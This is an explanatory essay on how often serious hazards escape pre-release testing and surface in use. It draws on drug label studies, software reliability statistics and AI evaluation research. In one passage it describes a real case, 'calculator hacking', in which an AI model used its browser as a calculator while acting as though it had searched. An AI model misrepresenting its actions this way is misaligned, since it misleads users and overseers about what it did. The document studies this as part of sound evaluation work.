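# How often serious hazards are first found in use rather than in testing before release

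## What to count: three measures that give different answers

Manufacturers test most complex products before selling them. Drug companies run clinical trials, aircraft makers fly prototypes, carmakers crash cars into barriers, and software companies run thousands of scripted checks on their programs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test new models with evaluations, sets of prompts and tasks meant to bring out dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Some products still turn out to have serious hazards that nobody knew about until customers were using them. Regulators and manufacturers then withdraw the product, recall it, add a warning or send out a repair. How often hazards are discovered this late is one measure of how far people can rely on the tests.

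It matters for AI because a test plan is largely a list of things to look for, which somebody has to write. An engineer who designs a brake can get most of that list from knowing its parts and how each can fail. AI developers have less to go on because they produce a model by training it on huge amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, says that developers cannot always predict which behaviours a new model will show or explain why it gives a particular output. It concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

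Current AI test plans look like lists of known risks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets for scoring models) by the kind of risk they target. Of these, 170 check for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed prompts known to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new instances of recognised risks, 5 cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely included in safety tests, and only 2 look for risks that nobody has foreseen.

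Company policies are similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Nine of the companies monitor two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the twelve scored above 10% on having a process for finding risk areas it had not already named. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more open-ended testing than it has promised.

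The list could also get harder to write as AI takes over more of the research that goes into new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that researchers who do less of that work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems that they need to spot errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) expects trouble sooner, because people may fail to keep up with the volume of AI output well before any single piece of it is too difficult for an expert. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a small example, in which researchers set groups of AI agents to work on problems in their own fields and got results faster than they could review them. This was an inconvenience for them, but the paper points out that in AI development it would leave developers with a technology they no longer fully understood.

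Older industries offer a comparison, and they have kept records for decades. Their designers mostly understood what they were building, but their tests still missed some serious hazards. The records count different things, and a reader who mixes up the measures can be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Hazards, testing and release

Safety specialists use the word "hazard" broadly. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a "potential source of harm". The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS (2021), uses the same definition and notes that it covers premises and activities as well as products. OPSS also gives a narrower European Union wording, under which a hazard is an intrinsic property of the product that may injure a consumer. The narrower sense suits a count of what tests miss, so here a hazard is a property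 of a product that can cause harm in some conditions of use, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. A serious hazard is one that can kill, injure gravely or cause comparable damage. Each industry sets its own threshold for "serious", so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold was used.

Pre-release testing covers all testing before general sale or use, including clinical trials, certification tests and model evaluations. Field discovery means first learning of a hazard from real use after release. This definition excludes hazards that the maker finds in its own laboratory after release and hazards that it already knew about at release. The second kind is common in software. *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter on software quality, explains that some of the faults in a delivered program are ones that developers found in testing but did not repair in time. Hazards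 that a company found in testing and withheld also belong to the second kind.

Field discoveries come in two kinds. A novel hazard is a kind of harm that nobody had listed before release. A known-but-rare hazard is one that people anticipated but whose size or frequency the tests could not establish. An odd behavior in OpenAI's models illustrates both, although it is far from a serious hazard. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Nobody had listed this behavior before it appeared with GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, a later model, the researchers were tracking it and forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and they attributed most of the error to differences between their simulation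 and real conditions.

The moment of release varies too. A drug is released when the regulator approves it for sale, an aircraft type when it is certified to carry airline passengers, and a car when it goes on sale to the public. A program is released each time a version is delivered to users, which can happen every few weeks. An AI model is usually released the day its developer opens it to customers, but staff may have been using it for some time. Williams and colleagues also tried their method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, partly because internal use carries risks of its own. Drugs differ because people have already taken them in trials before release, so a side effect that first injures a trial volunteer counts as a hazard that testing found. Most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less,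 The Hospitalist reported.

### Three measures and one example

A hypothetical industry has 25 products with 100 serious hazards between them. Pre-release tests find 90, and the makers fix them. The other 10 surface after release, in 8 of the products. User reports reveal 8 of the 10 hazards, and the makers' continued testing reveals 2. Each of the 10 leads to one corrective action, such as a recall or a new warning.

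| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-discovery share | 8 serious hazards first found in use | 100 serious hazards eventually known | 8% |
| Affected-product share | 8 products with a serious hazard found after release | 25 products released | 32% |
| Field-triggered share of corrections | 8 corrective actions that began with a report from use | 10 corrective actions | 80% |

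All three results are correct. A manufacturer could cite the 8% of serious hazards that users were the first to find, while a critic could cite the 80% of corrections that were made only after a user reported a problem.

The affected-product share is the easiest measure to misread, because it depends on how many hazards each product starts with as well as on how good the tests are. Suppose that tests have a 10% chance of missing each serious hazard, independently of the others. A product that starts with *n* hazards then has a probability of 1 − 0.9ⁿ of being released with at least one. That probability is 10% with one hazard, 34% with four (the average in the example), and over 98% with forty, although the tests are equally good in each case. The measure also treats a product with five late discoveries the same as a product with one. Brennan (2017) used this measure in *Significant Safety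 Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reporting that 32% of the new drugs approved in the US from 2001 through 2010 had a safety event after approval. This does not mean that trials missed 32% of the serious hazards.

The field-triggered share of corrections has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out the hazards caught by pre-release tests. If the 25 products had started with 1,000 serious hazards and those tests had found 990, customers could still have been the first to notice eight of the remaining ten, giving the same 80% share. The share describes the period after release and shows whether the maker or the customers tend to notice a problem first. A company could lower it by testing more after launch, without improving its pre-release tests.

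Anyone deciding whether to release a product needs to know what share of its serious hazards the tests will leave for users to find. The field-discovery share comes closest to this, because it is the only one of the three measures that divides late discoveries by all the serious hazards there were to find. In the example, it is slightly below the 10% of hazards that pre-release tests missed, because the makers found two of the late hazards themselves.

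### The missing denominator

This measure is also the hardest of the three to obtain. The numerator is often public, since recalls and safety warnings have to reach the product's owners. The denominator includes hazards that the maker found and fixed before anyone outside the company saw the product, and companies seldom publish those. If a company abandons a drug after a bad trial, the drug never appears on the list of approved drugs, even though testing worked as intended.

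Software engineers have come closest to a real figure. Jones (2021), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, defines a metric for the percentage of a program's defects that developers find and remove before delivery. He put the US average at about 85% in 2011, with the best projects above 99%. Engineers have to estimate the total number of defects because they can count only the ones they detect. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology give the usual approximation, which divides the defects found in a phase of work by the sum of those and the defects found later. Software companies can calculate this because they log bugs throughout development. However, the 85% average covers all defects, most of which endanger nobody, so it does not show what percentage of the few that could kill someone are removed before delivery.

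Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for AI models. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how each model performed on internal evaluations, but they keep much of this private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The public sees the failures that surface after release but very few of those that developers fixed beforehand.

The field-discovery share depends heavily on how many hazards the tests found. In the example, eight of the ten late discoveries came from use. If the tests found 10 hazards, the share is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If they found 90, it is 8%, and if they found 390, it is 2%. An outsider who can see only the ten late discoveries cannot tell these cases apart. Dividing the eight by those ten gives 80%, which is the field-triggered share of corrections rather than the field-discovery share.

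Even a company with complete records would be missing the hazards that nobody ever finds. Suppose the 25 products contain another 20 serious hazards that have not been discovered. The field-discovery share is still 8%, because it counts only known hazards. If users then encounter all 20, the share rises to 28 out of 120, or 23%, without any change in the tests. The share therefore depends on exposure, which is the amount of use in which a hazard could have appeared, such as patients treated, hours flown, kilometres driven or conversations held. A product that has been on sale for only six months will tend to look better than it should. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats observed harm as a lower bound on true harm and the absence of any warning sign as an unresolved question.

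*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sets an upper limit on the probability that the next use of an AI system will show a kind of failure testers have not seen. The method builds on a problem that the statistician I. J. Good worked on in 1953: after recording many animals in the wild, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a new species? The paper puts kinds of failure in place of species. The limit stays valid however often a developer checks it while deciding whether to stop testing.

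The method was tested on records of 5,001 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. At the start, the chance that a session would show a new category was around 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. Few of these failures would count as serious hazards, but the slow decline suggests that many kinds of failure can remain unseen even after thousands of sessions.

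A limit of this kind still cannot supply the denominator, because it applies to a probability, not a number of hazards. One hidden hazard that occurs once in a thousand uses produces the same figure as a thousand hidden hazards that each occur once in a million. The limit also doesn't reflect how bad the failure would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can cap the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited harm.

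## What a test programme can and cannot find

Testing can miss a hazard because it is too rare for the amount of testing, because the tests leave out the conditions that trigger it, or because nobody looks for that kind of harm or recognises it. Suppose a company gives a new drug to 3,000 trial patients. If the drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 20,000, there is an 86% chance that no trial patient will have it. If the drug is dangerous only in combination with a common heart medicine, and the company excluded people who take that medicine, the trial will not reveal the danger, however many patients it has. If the drug makes some patients gamble compulsively, the trial may contain dozens of cases, but doctors who ask only about physical symptoms will not record them.

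Repeating the same trial with ten times as many patients would help the company find only the liver failure. To find the other two hazards, it would have to enrol different patients or ask different questions. The US drug regulator, the FDA, similarly says in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) that a good safety assessment needs not only enough patients but also a broad enough range of them and the right checks on each one. The FDA does not expect even a large trial programme to identify every risk.

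### The rule of three

Rarity is the easiest of these problems to put numbers on. Suppose that every trial of a product has the same probability *p* of showing a particular harm, and that the trials are independent of one another. The probability that *n* trials in a row show no harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that still fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve, using natural logarithms:

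(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had performed a series of operations without a complication and might conclude that the risk was zero. They advised using it when *n* is above 30.

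If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the 95% upper limit on the reaction's frequency is about 1 in 1,000, which is 3 divided by the number of patients. The true frequency could be higher, but then the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 patients would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by a reaction's frequency gives the approximate number of patients a company needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

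| True frequency of the reaction | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 |

A drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will usually not appear in a trial of 3,000. If a million people then take the drug, the reaction will injure about 100 of them.

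A single case can reveal a hazard only if the harm is so unusual that doctors suspect the drug. Suppose that 1% of patients would have had a heart attack during the trial anyway, and that the drug raises this to 1.2%. The company would need roughly 43,000 patients on the drug and 43,000 on a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the drug instead caused a harm that almost never happens otherwise in 2 patients per 1,000, a trial that gave it to 1,500 patients would have a 95% chance of including a case. The FDA generally recommends that number of patients for drugs meant for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions.

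The limit is also much weaker for small groups of patients. The rule works for subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, but *n* is then the number of patients in the subgroup. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients are over 80 and none of them has a particular reaction, it could still affect 1 in 50 people of that age. For a group that the company left out of the trial, *n* is zero and the trial sets no limit.

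The upper limit is easily mistaken for an estimate. The guide describes regulatory advice to use the rule of three when assigning a frequency to side effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. Adding several limits together is also misleading. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism in each limit accumulates. Suppose that none of the 3,000 patients suffered any of ten different harms. Adding the ten limits suggests that up to 1 patient in 100 could suffer one of them, but applying the rule once to all ten harms together gives a limit of 1 in 1,000.

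*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test result with existing knowledge. For a drug, this could include how often similar drugs cause the same reaction. The combination should give a better estimate for a known risk, but it helps less with a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, because there are no earlier figures for it.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

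The rule of three applies to a harm that testers can name and count. Testers may also want to know how much is missing from their list. This is the species problem from the previous section, and it has a simple approximate answer called the Good–Turing estimate:

probability that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

For example, a developer runs 2,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds 60 failures, at most one per conversation. The developer sorts them into 20 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimated share of conversations that will show a kind of failure not on the developer's list is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. If the public then has a million conversations of the same sort, that is about 6,000 conversations.

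If the developer set aside one of the 2,000 conversations at random, there would be a 12 in 2,000 chance that it showed a kind of failure absent from the other 1,999, because exactly 12 conversations contain a kind that appears in no other. The next conversation should have about the same chance of showing a new kind of failure.

This only works if the next conversation resembles the tests. If adults tested the chatbot in English and teenagers then use it in Hindi, developers can't use the 0.6% to predict how often it will fail in new ways. Differences between tests and use can cause large errors even in estimates for a behaviour that developers already know about. They were the main reason OpenAI's researchers underestimated the rate of calculator hacking about twentyfold.

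The estimate also depends on whether testers notice failures and how they sort them. A tester with no medical training might record a chatbot's dangerous medical advice as a success because it sounds right. If testers sort failures into a few broad kinds, fewer kinds will appear exactly once and the estimate will fall, even though the chatbot is no safer. The estimate can also be zero when failures remain, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000 tests.

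When researchers report that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, suggests asking how thoroughly they looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The results of both statistical methods mean little without good answers to these questions.

### Why tests cannot show very low failure rates

Some failures have to be far rarer than 1 in 10,000. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at one per billion hours, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

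By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target ten times stricter in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and one failure is too few for a firm conclusion.

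Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes may not save enough time to make testing practical. As engineers fix bugs, a program fails less often, and they can fit a curve to the improvement and extend it. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

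The last bugs take so long to find because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. E. N. Adams of IBM measured how much bugs differ in frequency in a 1984 study of problem reports from nine of the company's software products. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces the results. In each product, 31% to 34% of the bugs were in the rarest group, and a user would meet any one of these about once in 5,000 years of running the program. The rarest group and the next-rarest, where the figure was about once in 1,600 years, together made up around 60% of all bugs. About 1% or less were in the most frequent group, where a user would meet each bug roughly once every 19 months.

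Faults this rare will nearly always be found in use, because customers run a program for much longer than its developers can test it. If 5,000 customers run the program continuously, a fault that each would meet once in 5,000 years will appear somewhere about once a year. Most of these faults make little difference to any one customer. But finding many faults before release is not very reassuring. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a major software system in which almost all the faults found in testing were in parts of the program that later had hardly any faults in operation.

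Littlewood and Strigini also found that returns diminish at much lower levels of reliability. During testing of one military-style command and control system, the total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time the program could be expected to run before failing again rose less than fourfold.

If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and an observer has no other information, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, an observer would essentially have to be confident of them before the test began.

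Testing can support more modest claims. A reactor's emergency shutdown system only has to work when the plant calls on it. Littlewood calculates that about 4,600 calls without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 calls, and about 46,000 are enough for once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test on the larger scale for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after its shutdown software was licensed. The tests available for the licensing decision were extensive but not a representative sample of what the plant would demand. Experts accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 calls instead of the one in 10,000 originally required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

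Computers have also become much faster since 1993. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they said engineers could now simulate very long tests, and that they themselves had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show. They thought the main doubts were now about the equipment that runs the tests and the method of deciding whether each result is correct. Faster computing makes rare hazards easier to find, but engineers still have to simulate the right conditions and recognise a failure. AI developers have the same difficulty. They can generate millions of test conversations, but they have to decide what the simulated users ask and which answers count as harmful.

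### What other evidence can add

Engineers often have reasons besides test results to trust a product. They may have analysed how it can fail, added backups or built similar products that worked well. These reasons can justify a stronger claim than testing alone, but they all depend on understanding the design.

Analysis is most useful when a product's behaviour changes smoothly. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 100 tonnes can be fairly confident that it will carry 50. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers usually cannot make this kind of inference about software, because it fails when particular events coincide rather than when some known stress gets too high. A mathematical proof can rule out certain errors in a program, but it relies on a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Estimates calculated from the failure rates of individual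 parts can also leave out something important, as Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries did. AI developers have less to analyse, because they cannot always explain why a model gives a particular output.

Adding a backup can make the failure rate very low if the two systems fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Independence is a reasonable assumption for two electronic parts that wear out separately, but less so for two programs that perform the same task. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

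Testing the combined system might not reveal the problem. In an example from Butler and Finelli, the two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, which makes the system about a thousand times less reliable than calculated. Engineers could test it for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure. Separate versions still help. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which combined versions failed less often than a single version did, but nobody could predict how large the benefit would be.

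A company's good record with similar products gives only limited confidence in a new one. Suppose its methods have produced ten very reliable systems out of ten. If there is no other reason to expect success, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use puts the probability that the next system will also be very reliable at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that it won't be, even on the generous assumption that it is just like the old ones. Engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are. For instance, Littlewood and Strigini ask whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar enough to software that controls it in flight.

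In practice, experts combine all this evidence by judgement. Littlewood notes that the safety records of recent airliners have supported their makers' claims from before the aircraft entered service, but that equally competent engineers were responsible for the Ariane 5 rocket disaster. He also describes a design that makes the judgement easier, in which a much simpler backup takes over if a complex main system fails. Suppose tests show that the main system fails once in 10,000 calls, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no faults. If a fault in the backup would be unrelated to failures of the main system, the two together should fail no more than once in a million calls. No feasible test of the whole system could show this, and the calculation is only credible if the backup is simple enough for engineers to check completely.

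## Drugs: how many show serious new risks after approval

Every approved drug has a label that lists its known risks, so researchers can look for new ones by comparing the label at approval with later versions. Their estimates of the share of drugs found to have serious new risks after approval range from about 10% to 52%. The estimates differ mostly because research teams defined "serious" differently and followed the drugs for different lengths of time.

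### Trials before approval and reports afterwards

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, but its faster approval routes often allow fewer or shorter ones. Most main trials last six months or less, so they can easily miss a harm that takes years to develop. Ingenol mebutate, a gel the European Union approved in 2012 for the skin condition actinic keratosis, is an extreme case. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* reports that 1,165 patients used it during development, none for more than three days. Researchers later linked the gel to a higher rate of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020.

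Once a drug is on sale, companies, doctors, hospitals and patients send the FDA reports of suspected side effects. According to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*, FDA staff screen the reports on certain new drugs every week for three years after approval. The agency also publishes a list of possible new risks, but stresses that a listed drug does not necessarily have the risk. Doctors and patients report fewer than 10% of side effects, according to an estimate cited in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002).

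If the evidence is sound, the company changes the label or, in the worst cases, stops selling the drug. The most prominent label change is a boxed warning, which the FDA can require for problems that may lead to death or serious injury.

### Four counts of approved drugs

The 32% figure that Brennan reported comes from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* by Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017). They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They looked for post-market safety events, which they defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication about a new risk. They found 123 events (3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications), which affected 71 of the drugs. Half of the affected drugs had been on the market for more than 4.2 years before the first event.

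Manufacturers withdrew the anti-inflammatory drug Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm because of risks to the heart and blood vessels, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva because of a rare, fatal brain infection. Most of the other events were less drastic. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KFF Health News that they ranged from relatively minor to serious (*Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*).

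Events were much more common among some types of drug than others. After adjusting for other differences, Downing and colleagues found 3.8 times as many events among psychiatric drugs as in the comparison group, and 1.9 times as many among biologicals (medicines made from living cells or organisms) as among conventional drugs. The share of drugs with an event ranged from 21% for cancer and blood disease drugs to 60% for psychiatric drugs, according to Fricker's report for the cancer news service ecancer.

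Lasser and colleagues used a stricter threshold, counting only new boxed warnings and safety withdrawals. They searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, for 548 drugs approved from 1975 through 1999, excluding biologicals. By 2000, 45 drugs had gained a boxed warning and companies had withdrawn 16. Five drugs were in both groups, so the total was 56, or 10.2%. The researchers estimated that this figure would reach 20% if every drug were on the market for 25 years.

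The highest figure comes from *FDA Drug Review* (1990), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress. The GAO compared the original and latest labels, word for word, of 198 drugs approved from 1976 through 1985. It counted a drug if a label change reflected a reaction that could put patients in hospital, keep them there longer, disable them severely or permanently, or kill them. By this test, 102 drugs (51.5%) had serious risks that emerged after approval. All but six were still on sale in 1989 because the FDA judged that their benefits outweighed the risks.

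The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, objected that GAO had counted rare reactions that no trial could have found, along with standard warnings that the FDA had added to whole classes of drugs. The department reviewed the 32 heart, blood-pressure and kidney drugs in the sample and accepted that 3 had shown a new risk, where GAO had counted 18. It said the label of one of the 18, the blood-pressure drug captopril, had changed when the FDA was lifting a restriction on the drug's use because it had come to consider it safer. GAO did not challenge these assessments but kept its count because it wanted to record every serious risk unknown at approval, whatever the source.

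The complaint about rare reactions is a fair defence of the FDA's reviewers, but those reactions still belong in a count of what trials miss. The complaint about standard warnings is stronger, because GAO itself acknowledged that some label changes extended a warning to similar drugs with no reports of the reaction in those drugs.

Lasser and colleagues left out biologicals. Of the 174 biologicals approved in the US or the European Union between January 1995 and June 2007, 41 (24%) had led to a boxed warning or a safety letter to health professionals by June 2008. The estimated chance of a first warning or letter was 14% within three years of approval and 29% within ten. At any given time, the first product of its kind was 3.7 times as likely to receive one as the products that followed it.

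| Drugs | What counted | Follow-up | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 approved in the US, 1976–85 (GAO) | Serious label change or withdrawal | About 3 to 13 years | 51.5% |
| 548 approved in the US, 1975–99 (Lasser and colleagues) | New boxed warning or withdrawal | Up to 25 years | 10.2% (20% estimated over 25 years) |
| 174 biologicals approved in the US or EU, 1995–2007 | Boxed warning, safety letter or withdrawal | Up to 13 years | 23.6% (29% estimated over 10 years) |
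| 222 approved in the US, 2001–10 (Downing and colleagues) | New boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | Median 11.7 years | 32.0% |

### Why the results differ so much

The share of drugs that show serious new risks after approval depends most on what counts as serious. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers the drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2018. Over a median of 6.7 years, 69% of them had at least one safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a boxed warning added or strengthened, or had their sales suspended. Most of these drugs already had a boxed warning at approval, and eight, or about 4% of the whole group, gained their first one later.

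Counting only withdrawals also gives a low figure. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 through 2009, or 4.2%, left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. Drugs are usually withdrawn when their risks outweigh their benefits, so this measure misses drugs that turn out to be dangerous but are still worth taking.

Label changes raise the count partly because companies rewrite labels for reasons other than new injuries. In 1979 the FDA began requiring labels to cover topics such as cancer risk and use in pregnancy. GAO ignored most of the resulting changes but counted a drug if the added information described a serious risk not previously on the label.

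The share of drugs found to have serious new risks also depends on how long they are followed. In GAO's sample, 59% of the drugs approved from 1976 through 1980 had a serious new risk, compared with 47% of those approved from 1981 through 1985. The older drugs had been in use for longer, although the 1979 rules may explain some of the difference.

Lasser and colleagues gave two figures because many of their 548 drugs were too recent to have been followed for long, and some of these would get warnings after the study ended. The researchers corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk for each period using only the drugs still under observation and then combines the periods.

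Suppose researchers have followed 50 drugs for ten years and another 50 for only five. In the first five years, 5 drugs in each group get a warning. In the next five, 9 of the 45 older drugs still without a warning get one. A simple count gives 19 drugs out of 100, or 19%. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chance of getting through the first period without a warning (90 out of 100) by the chance of getting through the second (36 out of 45). The result is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the ten-year risk is 28%. This is the better estimate if the newer drugs go on to get warnings at the same rate as the older ones. The 20% that Lasser and colleagues estimated relies on the same assumption, and only their oldest drugs provide data on what happens after two decades.

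How hard people look for side effects also affects how many they find. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs. The FDA required further studies of all 52, and for 13 of them those studies had to include a safety analysis. Twelve of those 13 drugs later had a safety action of some kind, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses of the drugs that worried it most, but the extra scrutiny could also have exposed risks that would otherwise have been missed.

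### Drugs approved since 2010

The largest recent study suggests that the rate may have fallen, but the evidence is weak. In *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019 until the end of 2024. They counted the same three kinds of event as Downing and colleagues, and 130 drugs (23.2%) had at least one. The median follow-up was 12.1 years, but some of the newest drugs had only five years.

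It is fairer to compare drugs over the same length of time after approval. Doernberg and colleagues split the drugs at March 2008, when a law that strengthened the FDA's safety powers took effect. Within five years of approval, 34 of the 164 earlier drugs (20.7%) had an event, compared with 57 of the 396 later ones (14.4%). This drop of about 30% fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers adjusted for the types of drug in each group and how the FDA had approved them, they instead estimated that events came earlier among the newer drugs, though that result could also be due to chance.

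The lower rate may reflect a rise in approvals of drugs for rare diseases between 1999 and 2018 rather than better trials. Fewer patients take these drugs, so hazards have fewer chances to appear. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs approved after October 2013, the time to a first event was about eight times as long for rare-disease drugs as for others.

The FDA seems to be acting sooner. Among drugs that had an event within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The new law could have contributed, because it let the FDA order a label change when a company would not agree to one, but the study was not designed to show cause and effect, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

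The studies' results are much closer together than 10% and 52% when they count roughly the same events. AJMC reports that 14.5% of the 560 drugs received new boxed warnings and 1.4% were withdrawn, so at most 15.9% would have met the stricter threshold that Lasser and colleagues used in their older study. Lasser and colleagues found 10.2%. The Hospitalist reported on a later count of drugs approved from 1975 through 2009, in which 15.2% received boxed warnings and 4.3% were withdrawn.

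Mooghali and colleagues studied 52 cancer drugs that are newer still, approved from 2011 through 2020. By April 2025, 69% of them had some kind of safety action, but most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Six drugs gained a boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. Some drugs may be in more than one of these groups, so at most 12 of the 52 (23%) meet the definition that Downing and colleagues used.

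### Does faster approval lead to more late discoveries?

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up the FDA's reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the act. After up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the act had gained a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The researchers could not establish that the act caused the difference.

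Approving a drug on less evidence seems to matter more for later safety problems than deciding quickly. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an indirect sign that a drug for a serious disease works, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among these drugs as among others. Drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision had 1.9 times as many as other drugs, but those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many. The researchers suggested to KFF Health News that the FDA can approve some drugs sooner because their applications contain clearer evidence of safety.

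*Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs approved between 1997 and 2016. Drugs that took faster routes to approval averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the rest, and their rate of changes to the most serious parts of the label was 48% higher. Among drugs approved after October 2013, Doernberg and colleagues found earlier safety events for two groups on faster routes, but also for drugs whose review took more than 400 days.

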